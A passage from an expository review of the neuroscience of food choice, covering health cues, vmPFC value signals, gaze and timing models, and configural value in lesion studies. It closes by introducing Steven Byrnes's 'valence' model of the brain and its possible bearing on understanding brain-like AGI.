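| Influence of health on wanting | Increased | 4.90 |
| Influence of taste on wanting | Decreased | −3.05 |
| Yes to tasty, unhealthy foods | Less often | −3.55 |
| Yes to untasty, unhealthy foods | Less often | −3.23 |
| Yes to untasty, healthy foods | More often | 2.65 |
| Yes to tasty, healthy foods | No significant change | |

The taste cue did not significantly increase the influence of taste, probably because taste already dominated when people chose naturally. It slightly reduced the influence of health (*t* = −2.28), but did not significantly change how often people said yes to any kind of food.

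The vmPFC was more active when people wanted a food more, and this relation was about equally strong under all three cues, as expected of a signal of overall value. People whose choices shifted more towards health after the health cue had a larger increase in the vmPFC's response to how healthy a food was (regression coefficient 0.69, *p* < 0.005).

Hare, Malmaud and Rangel conclude that the cue made the vmPFC more responsive to health. But their main evidence is this correlation across participants, which could exist even if the average response had not changed. They also measured each participant's response around the location where activity best tracked that participant's decisions. As in the research on dieters, choosing the location this way could by itself produce part of the correlation.

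The researchers also modelled how the vmPFC and three lateral prefrontal areas influence one another. In their preferred model, two areas that were more active after the health cue strengthened the coupling between the vmPFC and a part of the dlPFC that tracked healthiness. That model had a 25 per cent probability of being the best of the final eight, and the others ranged from 6 to 19 per cent, so the data only weakly favour this account of how the cue works.

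Cues can also lead to healthier choices without mentioning health. Petit and colleagues drew people's attention to either the healthiness or the taste of healthy foods, and choices did not differ significantly between the two cues. Both cues increased activity in the OFC and vmPFC during healthy choices. People with a higher body mass index made more healthy choices when the cue concerned taste. Healthier choices alone don't show that the health weight has risen, because someone who chooses an apple after thinking about how crisp it is may give health no more weight than before.

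Food labels have had a less consistent effect on the vmPFC. In *From attributes to value*, red frames, which mark a food as unhealthy, raised vmPFC activity when people bid for foods, but green and yellow frames did not. The change was in average activity, so it doesn't show that healthiness had more influence. A signal of the food's value should have fallen if people took the warning into account.

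### From pictures to a buffet

Choices about pictures may not predict what people eat when food is in front of them. Medic, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2016), in *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment in Overweight*, compared the two in 23 lean and 40 overweight people. Participants ate breakfast before 8 a.m. and then made hypothetical choices in the scanner between a neutral food and 50 others. At 1 p.m. they had half an hour to eat as much as they liked from a buffet that included quiche, sandwiches, trifle, yogurt and chocolate.

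In the scanner, health influenced the choices of lean and overweight people about equally, and the health coefficient in the vmPFC did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.09). At the buffet, the groups ate similar amounts in total, but lean people ate more of the tasty, healthy foods and overweight people ate more of the tasty, unhealthy ones.

Among both lean and overweight people, those with a larger health coefficient in the vmPFC ate a larger share of healthy food at lunch (standardised coefficient 0.26, *p* = 0.03). Overweight people still ate a smaller share than lean people with the same coefficient (−0.37, *p* = 0.002). Together, the neural coefficient and weight group explained 22 per cent of the variation. Replacing the neural coefficient with the health weight from people's hypothetical choices raised this to 35 per cent. Among overweight people only, those who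 scored higher on an impulsivity questionnaire ate a smaller share of healthy food.

Medic and colleagues infer that the presence of real food overrides earlier judgements of health in overweight people. However, they did not measure the health weight at the buffet as they had in the scanner, so they could not compare the two directly. The buffet also differed in other ways, since people were hungrier by then, could combine several foods and would actually eat what they took. Health already had little influence in the scanner, which left little for real food to override. Across the whole sample, its average effect on scanner choices fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06), and its effect on the vmPFC was far from significant (*p* = 0.38). Researchers could test the explanation by offering the same foods as pictures and on plates, with real consequences in both cases, and estimating the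 health weight for each.

### How gaze enters the drift-diffusion model

Attention can also shift several times during a single choice. Cameras can record where a person looks, and many researchers treat this as a measure of attention. In the basic drift-diffusion model, the difference in value between the options sets the average rate at which evidence accumulates. The version with gaze, called the *attentional drift-diffusion model*, reduces the value of whichever option the person is not looking at by multiplying it by a number θ. For a choice between an apple and a chocolate bar, the average rates at which evidence moves towards the apple are

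looking at the apple: *V*apple − θ*V*chocolate

looking at the chocolate: θ*V*apple − *V*chocolate

If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference, and if it is 0, only the option in view counts. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* estimated θ for 20 people and found an average of 0.77, so an option lost about 23 per cent of its value while people looked at the other. Individual estimates ranged from 0.55 to 1.25. An estimate above 1 means that the option out of view counted more than the one in view, though such an estimate may only reflect noise.

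In the earlier example, the apple was worth 1.0 and the chocolate 0.8. With θ at 0.77, evidence moves towards the apple at a rate of 1.0 − 0.77 × 0.8 = 0.384 while the person looks at the apple. While she looks at the chocolate, the rate is 0.77 × 1.0 − 0.8 = −0.03, so evidence moves slightly towards the chocolate even though she values it less. She would have to look at the chocolate about 93 per cent of the time for the evidence to favour it on average, or about 60 per cent if θ were 0.3. The size of the discount therefore determines whether gaze can regularly reverse a preference or only affect close decisions.

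Because θ multiplies value, looking at a disliked food should make a person less likely to choose it. If gaze instead added a fixed bonus, looking at any food would make the person more likely to choose it, whether they liked it or not. An experiment with disliked foods could distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment that estimated θ at 0.77 used only foods that participants had rated positively.

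Researchers can extend the model to attributes by adding a second discount, φ, for the attribute the person is not considering. While she considers attribute 1 of the left option, the average rate towards that option is

*w*₁(*a*₁L − θ*a*₁R) + φ*w*₂(*a*₂L − θ*a*₂R)

where L and R stand for left and right. When she turns to attribute 2, φ moves to the first term. When she turns to the right option, θ moves to the attributes of the left one.

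Suppose θ is 1, φ is 0.5, and the weights are 0.6 for taste and 0.2 for health. The chocolate is one point better than the apple on taste and four points worse on health. While she thinks about taste, evidence moves towards the chocolate at a rate of 0.6 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. While she thinks about health, it moves towards the apple at a rate of 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.5. If she spends more than about 71 per cent of the time on taste, the evidence favours the chocolate on average, even though the weights favour the apple. A regression on her choices would return a smaller health weight but would not show that attention was the cause.

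An eye tracker can measure attention to an attribute only if each attribute has its own place on the screen, as in Perkins and Rich's experiment with monkeys and bars. A photograph of chocolate doesn't show taste and health in separate places.

### Gaze and value signals in the brain

Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2011) tested whether value signals depend on gaze. People in the scanner chose between two items while the researchers controlled which one they looked at and when. Activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum followed the value of the item in view minus the value of the other. The signal therefore changed sign when a person looked from one item to the other, even though their preferences stayed the same.

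*Orbitofrontal Cortex Value Signals Depend on Fixation Location during Free Viewing* reports that many OFC cells in monkeys encode where the animal is looking. Some of them also respond more strongly to a cue's value when the animal looks near it.

The experiment that estimated θ gives weaker support for the vmPFC result. Participants chose between two lotteries, each containing three to six snacks. Every few seconds they saw one snack drawn from each lottery, until they were ready to choose. They saw about six pairs per choice on average. Spreading out the decision let the researchers separate the value of the snacks on the screen from the evidence accumulated from earlier draws.

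In the main analysis, vmPFC activity did not significantly follow the gaze-weighted value of the snacks on screen. When the researchers used each person's own θ, the result was marginal (*p* = 0.052). Activity rose with the accumulated gaze-weighted evidence in the main analysis (*p* = 0.002), but it fell as the accumulated evidence without gaze weighting rose (*p* = 0.002). The relation with gaze-weighted evidence was more consistent in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the frontal lobe that helps prepare movements. Participants chose by pressing a button, which may partly explain that region's involvement.

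Some of the disagreement comes from the main analysis, which used the size of the gaze-weighted difference and ignored its sign. Suppose one snack is worth 7 and the other 3, and the person looks only at the worse one. Based on the 2011 experiment, the signal should be 3 − 7 = −4, whereas this analysis gives the better snack no weight and predicts +3. A second analysis was closer to the 2011 test because it included a term that combined the signed value difference with where the person was looking, but it found no significant effect in the vmPFC.

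An earlier version of the paper, *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in ventral and dorsal medial prefrontal*, seemed to give more support to a gaze-dependent signal in the vmPFC. One reviewer thought the link between vmPFC activity and the item in view was quite clear and replicated the 2011 result. The final paper describes activity related to the snacks on the screen as weak and inconsistent. It neither confirms nor refutes a gaze-dependent signal, because it had 20 participants and its conclusions depend on the analysis.

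### Whether looking causes preference

People tend to choose what they have looked at longer. This could be because attention increases an option's value, or because people look more at things they already like. Just before choosing, they are also more likely to look at the item they will pick, which psychologists call the *gaze cascade*. If someone has already decided on an apple and keeps looking at it while reaching for it, the extra looking time will be associated with the choice without having affected it.

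The lottery experiment addressed part of this problem. After the researchers accounted for the snacks' values, people were still more likely to choose the lottery they had looked at longer (coefficient 1.642). If two lotteries are equally good, someone who spends 60 per cent of the time looking at one has about a 58 per cent chance of choosing it. The coefficient was almost the same (1.636) when the researchers left out the final pair of snacks, so the effect does not come only from looks just before the choice. But participants could look where they liked, so an early preference could have drawn their gaze throughout the trial.

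Experiments that control attention provide stronger evidence. The lottery paper cites five studies, published between 2015 and 2023, as showing that directing attention to one option can influence choice. In the 2011 brain experiment, participants' preferences could not have determined where they looked, so the change in the vmPFC signal cannot have come from people looking at what they liked.

The evidence therefore supports an effect of attention on choice, but preference probably also affects gaze. The link between gaze and choice in free viewing reflects both effects, so a θ estimated from such data may overstate how much attention changes value.

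### When an attribute starts to count

The gaze model assumes that all attributes are available from the start and that attention only changes how much they count. But some may become available later. People can quickly tell that chocolate is delicious, but they may take longer to judge how healthy it is.

Suppose that taste has a weight of 0.6 per second and health 0.2 per second. The chocolate is again one point better on taste and four points worse on health. When both attributes count, evidence for the chocolate changes by 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2 per second, so the full weights favour the apple. But suppose health starts 0.3 seconds after taste. Taste alone moves the evidence 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 towards the chocolate before health has any effect. From then on, after *t* seconds,

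evidence for chocolate = 0.6*t* − 0.8(*t* − 0.3) = 0.24 − 0.2*t*

This is positive until 1.2 seconds. If she chooses at 1 second, health has counted for only 0.7 seconds, so her choice looks as if health had a weight of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In general, if health starts to count *d* seconds late, its apparent weight at time *t* is its real weight multiplied by 1 − *d*/*t*.

| Time of choice | Evidence for chocolate | Apparent health weight |
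|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.6 s | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 s | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1.2 s | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2.0 s | −0.16 | 0.17 |

Her threshold determines when she chooses. Ignoring noise, if the threshold is 0.15, the evidence reaches it after a quarter of a second, before health has begun to count, and she takes the chocolate. If it is 0.20, the evidence never reaches the threshold for the chocolate, but reaches the one for the apple after 2.2 seconds. She can therefore choose differently when she is in a hurry and her threshold is lower, even with the same weights and delay.

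### Tracking the mouse

Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness*, looked for such a delay in 28 students. Participants rated 160 foods for taste, health and overall liking, then read a short text about healthy eating intended to encourage self-control. In most trials, they chose between two foods by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of the top corners. The foods appeared only once the mouse was moving, so participants had to start moving it before they could decide.

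The researchers divided every movement into 101 equal steps. At each step, they regressed the angle of movement on the differences in taste and health between the two foods. If taste affects the angle earlier than health does, it has presumably entered the decision earlier.

For the group, taste began to have a lasting effect at step 55 and health at step 67. When the researchers estimated the times for each person, health began to have an effect on average about 9 per cent of a trial later than taste. They convert this to about 195 milliseconds, though 9 per cent of the average mouse trial (1,814 milliseconds) is closer to 165. The comparison covers only 19 people, because health never had a lasting significant effect in about a third of the participants. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.032) but would not pass the usual threshold in a two-sided one.

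When one food was tastier and the other healthier, participants chose the healthier one 25 per cent of the time on average (range 2 to 78 per cent). Sullivan and colleagues split them into two groups by how often they did so.

| Group | Taste starts to count | Health starts to count |
|---|---|---|
| More self-control | Step 60 | Step 67 |
| Less self-control | Step 56 | Step 85 |

If each attribute had a constant influence from its starting step to the end, health would have influenced the choice for 83 per cent as long as taste in the first group, but only 36 per cent as long in the second. A delay as long as the second group's could make someone who cares about health seem nearly indifferent to it.

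These steps mark when an effect became statistically detectable, which may be later than when it began. Weak effects take longer to detect, so if taste and health started together but health had a smaller weight, health would appear to start later. The delay would also look longest in people who care least about health, and they would make fewer healthy choices anyway.

To address this, Sullivan and colleagues measured when each attribute reached successive percentages of its final influence, from 10 to 90, and worked backwards to estimate when the influence began. This measure depends much less on the size of the final weight. In the original analysis, differences in timing explained 39 per cent of the variation in self-control, or 29 per cent without the people in whom health never became significant. With the new measure, timing differences explained 13 per cent, and the relation was no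 longer significant (*p* = 0.059). Most of the apparent effect of timing on self-control may therefore have come from differences in the weights.

Two more studies support the finding that taste comes first. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* used the same kind of measure and found that taste began to have an effect after 899 milliseconds and health after 1,044 (*p* = 0.001 for the difference). Neuroscience News' *When Taste and Healthfulness Compete, Taste Has a Hidden Advantage* describes a study of 79 young adults by Sullivan and Huettel, who again conclude that people take longer to include health in their choices. The delay of about 145 milliseconds in the first study could still be partly due to health having a weaker effect.

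The mouse-tracking data are better evidence for the order in which the brain processes the attributes than for when it first processes them. Harris and colleagues recorded scalp activity related to a food's value within a quarter of a second, long before taste detectably affected the movement of the computer mouse. The hand takes time to respond, and researchers can detect an effect only once its path has clearly changed.

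### Separating timing from strength

Choices alone can't always distinguish a late start from a small weight. A person with a real health weight of 0.14 and no delay would make the same choice after 1 second as the person in the example, who has a delay and a real weight of 0.2. With more time, the evidence would continue to favour the chocolate for the person with the smaller weight, by 0.04 more each second, but would begin to favour the apple after 1.2 seconds for the person with the delay. Response times therefore contain information that an ordinary regression on choices doesn't use.

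Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions*, used a drift-diffusion model that can vary over time within a decision and give each attribute both a weight and a starting time. They applied it to data from four experiments, including manipulations of attention and neural activity, and concluded that separate mechanisms determine when and how strongly an attribute affects a decision.

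A health cue could affect choices either by increasing the weight on health or by bringing healthiness to mind before the food appears, which would remove the delay. In the example, removing the delay would raise the apparent weight at 1 second from 0.14 to 0.20. Some experiments have found much larger changes, where health had almost no influence on choices without a cue and a strong influence after one. Considering health earlier could explain those changes only if people normally consider it too late to affect most choices. It also wouldn't explain why the cue reduced the influence of taste, unless thinking about health first also delayed taste.

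The brain data are ambiguous in the same way. A scanner blurs several seconds of activity together, so if the vmPFC signal includes health only in the last part of a decision, its health coefficient will be small, just as it would be if health had a small weight throughout. Some of the dieters whose vmPFC did not detectably respond to health may have been considering it too late.

In the lottery experiment, a point of value in the final pair of snacks seemed to affect the choice about four times as much as a point in the earlier pairs (coefficients of 0.257 and 0.062). But the regression overestimates the final pair's weight. People stop when the evidence reaches their threshold, so the last pair tends to be one that impressed them more than its ratings would predict. This bias would appear even if people treated every pair equally. To measure the effect of timing without it, researchers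 would have to decide when each choice ends.

If health information does arrive late, slowing people down may help. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Processing Speed Helps Determine Whether We Choose Carrots Over Chocolates*, Sullivan suggests adding a waiting period to give health information time to affect the choice, or posting calorie counts prominently so that people process that information sooner. The model predicts that a wait will help only people who keep weighing the options and whose evidence has not already reached the threshold for chocolate. Someone whose real health weight is 0.14 will still prefer the chocolate after waiting.

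## Values that are not a sum of attributes

Self-control, attention and timing change how much each attribute counts, but in all the models so far a person still adds the attributes up. For some options, no set of weights gives the right value. A left or right glove alone is worth almost nothing, but together they keep both hands warm. This kind of value is *configural*, meaning that it depends on the combination of attributes rather than the sum of their separate values. Researchers call additive value *elemental*.

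Suppose a pair of gloves is worth 1 and a single glove is worth 0.

| | No right glove | Right glove |
|---|---|---|
| No left glove | 0 | 0 |
| Left glove | 0 | 1 |

Let *L* be 1 if the left glove is there and 0 if it isn't, and let *R* do the same for the right glove. A weighted sum then gives the value *w*₁*L* + *w*₂*R*. The left glove alone is worth 0, so *w*₁ must be 0, and *w*₂ must be 0 for the same reason. But then the pair is worth 0 as well. Adding a constant doesn't help, because having no gloves is also worth 0. The solution is an *interaction term*, which puts a weight on the product of the two attributes:

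*V* = *w*₁*L* + *w*₂*R* + *w*₃*LR*

The product *LR* is 1 only for the pair, so setting *w*₃ to 1 and the other weights to 0 reproduces the whole table.

A weighted sum can predict people's choices quite well even when their values are configural. If all four cases here are equally common, the best-fitting sum is −0.25 + 0.5*L* + 0.5*R*. It is off by 0.25 in every case, but it accounts for two-thirds of the variation in value and ranks the pair first.

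### People with frontal lobe damage

Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, tested whether people with frontal lobe damage could use both kinds of value. Twelve participants had damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a term that covers the vmPFC and the neighbouring OFC. All 12 had damage in the medial OFC, but only eight had damage in the vmPFC. Another 12 participants had frontal damage elsewhere, and 24 were healthy people of similar age and education. The experiment is also a chapter of Pelletier's doctoral thesis, *The role of the ventromedial frontal lobe in assigning value to objects and spatial locations* (2020).

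The researchers used *fribbles*, artificial objects with a main body and four appendages that each come in three forms. Participants learned what fribbles were worth by watching mock auctions. In the configural condition, the price depended on the combination of two appendages, neither of which predicted it alone. In the elemental condition, each appendage had its own price. Participants then chose between pairs of fribbles and received a bonus based on the value of their picks.

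The table shows how strongly value influenced the patients' choices compared with those of healthy people, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means the influence was the same.

| What the value depended on | Ventromedial damage | Other frontal damage |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of appendages | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.84) | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.43) |
| Two separate appendages | 0.93 (0.64 to 1.37) | 1.64 (1.03 to 2.59) |

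If a step in value tripled a healthy person's odds of choosing the better combination, it would multiply the odds for someone with ventromedial damage by only about 1.7 (3 × 0.58). The ventromedial group was also less accurate with combinations than the healthy group (*p* = 0.01) and the other patients (*p* = 0.04). Trouble telling the fribbles apart is unlikely to explain these results, because the ventromedial group scored 91 per cent on a test that required participants to notice combinations, not significantly different from the healthy group's 96 per cent.

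The evidence that ventromedial damage spares simple sums is weaker. The two confidence intervals for the ventromedial group overlap, and the gap between configural and elemental accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.11), nor did it in a smaller set of trials of matched difficulty (*p* = 0.64). Pelletier and Fellows accept that the region may be needed for sums under some conditions. All participants did the configural condition first, so practice could have improved performance in the elemental one.

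Pelletier and Fellows suggest that people don't need the region to *learn* the value of combinations, because the patients passed the learning tests without significantly more training than healthy people. But participants learned the fribbles in sets of three, and a person can always match three prices by giving each appendage its own value. If the fribbles Ax, By and Cz cost $7, $14 and $21, she can learn that A is worth $7, B $14 and C $21, and ignore x, y and z. That strategy fails only when she has to choose among fribbles from both sets. The patients may therefore never have learned the combinations. A memory test ten minutes after training doesn't show whether they did, because it covered only single appendages, which the ventromedial group remembered with 99 per cent accuracy.

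### How well someone could do by adding

Ryan-Lortie, Pelletier and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 39 healthy adults (*Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, 2023). These were the average prices in the configural condition.

| | Upper part A | Upper part B | Upper part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower part x | $7 | | $28 |
| Lower part y | $42 | $14 | |
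| Lower part z | | $35 | $21 |

The three cheapest fribbles are Ax, By and Cz. Together they contain each of the six parts exactly once, and so do the three most expensive. If each part had its own fixed value, both trios would have the same total, but the real totals are $42 and $105. Someone who chose by adding part values could get at most 12 of the 15 possible pairs right, or 80 per cent.

Participants chose the better fribble 89 per cent of the time on average, so many must have used the combinations. In the elemental condition, they were right 95 per cent of the time on trials of similar difficulty. The 80 per cent limit also affects how to interpret the effects of brain damage. If the prices in the patient experiment had the same structure, a patient who had completely lost configural value could still have chosen well above chance by adding up attribute values, and her impairment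 would have looked mild.

### The same objects in the scanner

Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2021), in *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Assessing “the Value of the Whole”*, looked for the same distinction in healthy people. After excluding participants who bid inaccurately, they had 33 people tested outside the scanner and 42 inside it. Everyone learned the prices of six configural and six elemental fribbles, then bid for them. The two sets had the same overall values, so they differed only in how value depended on the parts.

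Bids were about equally accurate in both conditions. In the scanner, they missed the true price by an average of 2.55 shekels for configural fribbles, whose value depended on combinations of attributes, and 2.18 shekels for elemental fribbles, whose value was the sum of their attributes' values (*p* = 0.065). Activity in the vmPFC rose with value for configural fribbles but not for elemental ones, and this difference was significant. This fits the results from patients.

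The researchers had predicted that the signal would appear while participants were looking at the fribble, but it appeared while they were entering their bids. Participants had to move a slider further to enter higher values, so movement and value were hard to separate. Within the cluster that showed the difference, activity fell as elemental value rose. The researchers warn that this result is circular, because they had picked the cluster for showing a difference.

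They also examined the perirhinal cortex, a region on the inner side of the temporal lobe that helps people recognise objects by their combinations of features. While people looked at the fribbles, its activity was more positively related to value in the configural condition than in the elemental one (*p* = 0.016), although neither relation was significant on its own. The researchers found no increase in coupling between this region and the vmPFC, but the study wasn't designed to detect one.

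People also looked back and forth between the two relevant appendages more often when a fribble's value depended on their combination, and looked at each appendage for longer when the value was a sum. This was true both in and out of the scanner.

### What the vmPFC signal for sums could mean

These results fit poorly with the standard view that the vmPFC adds attributes together. If people need the region mainly for values that depend on how attributes combine, it is unclear why it responded to both attributes of the T-shirts, whose values appeared to be simple sums of the two.

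Pelletier and colleagues suggest that everyday valuation mixes the two processes. A person might judge a T-shirt as a whole even if the result equals a weighted sum of its look and meaning. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any value signal in the vmPFC could then count as configural. A direct test would have to vary how people arrive at a value while keeping the value the same, as the fribble experiment did.

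Alternatively, the vmPFC may represent sums without being essential for them. The scanner study averaged activity over voxels, so it could have missed a sum visible only in patterns across voxels. Kahnt and colleagues found additive values in such patterns in 2011. Patients may also be able to compute sums with what remains of the region, since 11 of the 12 in the ventromedial group had damage on only one side of the brain.

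The elemental task may also be a poor model of how people value food, since people who want chocolate don't usually retrieve a number for its sweetness and another for its texture. Participants in the task learned prices and were told to add them, so they could do it as arithmetic. Pelletier and colleagues make a similar point, and describe configural choices as relying more on associative memory.

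Some choices may not require the brain to compute a total value. A person can compare two objects part by part, upper with upper and lower with lower, as Perkins and Rich's monkeys seemed to do with bars. Consistent with this, Ryan-Lortie and colleagues found that people looked back and forth between the two fribbles an average of 1.95 times per choice in the elemental condition and 1.33 times in the configural one. Part-by-part comparison can't explain the scanner results, though, because participants in the scanner saw one fribble at a time and had to bid its total value.

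The patient study doesn't identify any other region that computes simple sums. Value influenced elemental choices slightly more in people with other frontal damage than in healthy people, although the paper's discussion describes these patients as having difficulty with such choices.

*Under construction* raises another possibility, that patients with ventromedial damage can't form an overall concept of an option and so rely on its separate elements. This is close to the theory that the OFC represents the state of a task, including things the person can't see directly. On that theory, patients would fail because they couldn't keep track of which combination they were facing, even if their brains could still compute value. In an experiment in Pelletier's thesis, ventromedial damage also impaired choices when value depended only on an object's location. This suggests that the region helps link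 value to relations between things as well as to the parts of one object.

### Other studies of brain damage

Several earlier experiments also found that ventromedial damage changes how people weigh some attributes but not others. Xia and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose between political candidates from their faces. Those with ventromedial damage gave less weight than others to how competent a candidate looked, but about the same weight to attractiveness. Vaidya, Sefranek and Fellows (2017), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Alters how Specific Attributes are Weighed in Subjective Valuation*, studied judgements of artworks. Patients gave less weight than others to a picture's emotional content, but relied as much on simpler properties, such as visual balance. Judging the emotion in a painting may depend on combining a face with the scene around it, which would make emotion a configural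 attribute, but Vaidya and colleagues did not test this directly.

Other results suggest that ventral frontal cortex does more than value unusual combinations of attributes. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed of value-based preference judgments*, argued that if the brain needs value signals from this region to choose, damage should disrupt even a choice between chocolate and vanilla. Patients' judgements were less accurate, though this could still fit the narrower role if ordinary snacks also have configural value.

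In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), 25 people with vmPFC damage chose between resting and working for rewards, and they were less sensitive to effort than the comparison groups. Effort and reward are separate attributes that people can trade off, so the region may matter for some choices that don't involve learned combinations. Fellows (2006) found that patients with vmPFC damage, when given a table of attributes, tended to evaluate one option at a time instead of comparing options attribute by attribute. This is also hard to explain if the region is needed only for judging options as wholes.

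However, vmPFC damage doesn't usually make people's preferences incoherent. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) had patients choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more than other people's, but their preferences weren't circular. Earlier studies had reported circular preferences, but noisy choices can produce them by chance. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of people with vmPFC damage, reports that the effects on consistency are small or absent and that patients still make decisions readily.

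Together, the lesion studies show that the region contributes to valuation but isn't the only part of the brain that can value things. A special role in valuing combinations of attributes is plausible. The fribble experiments are the best evidence for it, but they come from overlapping teams using the same kind of object, and the patient study did not show a significant difference between combinations and sums.

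### When value depends on the other options

When value is configural, an option's value is not a weighted sum of its attributes. Value can also depend on the other options available or on what a person has seen recently. Each option's value may then still be a weighted sum, but with weights that change with the situation.

Suppose the brain rescales each attribute to fit the range a person has encountered recently. The chocolate in the earlier example is one point tastier than the apple and four points less healthy, so with weights of 0.6 for taste and 0.2 for health, its value is 0.2 lower. If the recent range of taste halves, full rescaling doubles the taste weight to 1.2. The chocolate's value is then higher by 1.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, even though neither food has changed.

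In the juice experiments, neurons in monkey OFC adjusted to the range of values on offer. Some human OFC sites also responded to the value of snacks from earlier rounds of an auction. But both results concern the value of whole offers, so they don't show that the brain rescales taste and health separately. Rescaling in one region also need not change choices, because regions that receive its signal could correct for the range.

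The evidence from monkeys on the effect of other options is mixed. Some cells are menu-invariant, but Perkins and Rich found comparisons between drinks. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), human participants had to choose the option most likely to win and then bet on the result. The previous bet and the option they had turned down both biased healthy people's bets. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduced such biases, which suggests that the region helps bring context into a decision. The study included 17 people with damage on one side of the medial frontal lobe and one rare patient with damage on both sides.

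Gaze is another kind of context that influences choice, but its effect doesn't seem to require the vmPFC. Vaidya and Fellows (2015), in *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, compared 33 people who had frontal damage with 27 healthy people. Damage to the vmPFC did not change how strongly looking at an option influenced choice, but damage higher on the medial surface strengthened the effect. In an earlier experiment, vmPFC activity had depended on where people looked.

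### How far food choices depart from a sum

Monkeys can show a *less-is-more* effect, preferring a good item alone to the same item with a poorer one added. If a grape is worth 1 and a piece of cucumber 0.2, their sum is 1.2, but the animal acts as if it had averaged them to 0.6. *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* (Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in a task of this kind, vmPFC damage changed macaques' choices between high-value and combined options. In healthy macaques, vmPFC activity reflected subjective value, but in the opposite direction from the usual human signal.

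Researchers still largely haven't measured how far people's values in ordinary food choice depart from a sum of attributes. The closest brain evidence comes from Barron and colleagues (2013), who asked people to imagine eating new foods made from two familiar ingredients. Activity in the ventromedial frontal lobe and hippocampus followed the value of the combination, even after the researchers accounted for the value of each ingredient. This suggests that a combination's value was not simply the sum of its ingredients' values, but it doesn't show how large the difference was.

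For other goods, departures from additivity seem modest. Adding the product of look and meaning did not significantly improve predictions for T-shirts, and adding products of features improved predictions only slightly for paintings. The nutrient experiment provides little evidence about how additive food values are, because its weighted sum left variation in bids that comes from noise and missing attributes as well as any interactions.

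How far values depart from a sum probably also depends on which attributes researchers choose. A taste rating already covers the whole food. Someone who loves salt and caramel together will give salted caramel a high taste rating, so a model based on taste and health can fit her choices without an interaction term, while a model based on salt and caramel would need one. Researchers could measure this interaction by having her bid for four versions of the same dessert. If she bids £2.00 for the version with both, £1.20 with caramel only, £0.80 with salt only and £0.50 with neither, the interaction is worth 2.00 − 1.20 − 0.80 + 0.50, or 50p, whereas it would be zero if her values were additive.

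## What this suggests for decomposing valence in brain-like AGI

Whether salted caramel is worth more than its ingredients depends on which attributes a researcher starts with. The same difficulty affects a proposal by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Byrnes thinks the brain gives every thought a single score, its *valence*, and that this score is roughly the sum of contributions from the concepts in the thought. He is mainly interested in *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that learns and chooses using the same main algorithms as the human brain. If he is right, engineers might be able to split the valence of such a system's plans into parts and see what makes each plan attractive to it.

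Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and perhaps nobody will. An essay sympathetic to Byrnes in the magazine Asterisk notes that he doesn't expect today's large language models to become generally intelligent. It concludes that if they do, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

### One signal for every thought

Byrnes (2023) introduces his *Valence series* of blog posts with the example of someone who thinks, "I could open the window right now." If the thought has positive valence, it stays in her mind and she may open the window. If it has negative valence, her brain discards it and searches, partly at random, for another. He compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming in a good direction and otherwise turns at random.

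Valence in this sense is different from pleasure. A cold person may not enjoy walking upstairs for a sweater, but the thought of doing so can still have positive valence because it includes getting warm. Valence also belongs to a thought rather than an activity. Going to the gym may appeal to someone when she thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and put her off a moment later when she thinks of the gym as loud, cold and smelly.

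On this definition, anyone who does something must have had a thought about it with positive valence, which Byrnes accepts is almost a tautology. The same is true of subjective value when economists infer it from choices. But the claim that a single brain signal plays this role could still be false. Byrnes argues that a person deciding between the couch and the gym can do only one of them, so her brain has to weigh all the considerations against each other, and a single signal is the only sensible way he has heard of to do this. The monkeys that compared drinks one attribute at a time suggest another way, in which the brain combines the differences between the drinks on each attribute without computing a total for either drink.

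In the second post of the series, *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes traces all valence back to *innate drives*, circuits specified by the genes. Some make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and he thinks there are probably hundreds of others, including social ones. The brain also learns to guess what valence a thought should have. If opening Twitter often leads to a notification that someone liked a post, the thought of opening Twitter becomes more attractive. The brain uses this guess as the valence unless an innate drive overrides it.

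### Is valence a sum over concepts?

Byrnes's example of an additive thought is imagining a teddy bear on your bed. According to *Valence & Normativity*, the thought's valence combines the valences of this particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on your bed, fuzzy things and so on. The weight of each depends on how you are thinking about the bear, including which aspects you attend to.

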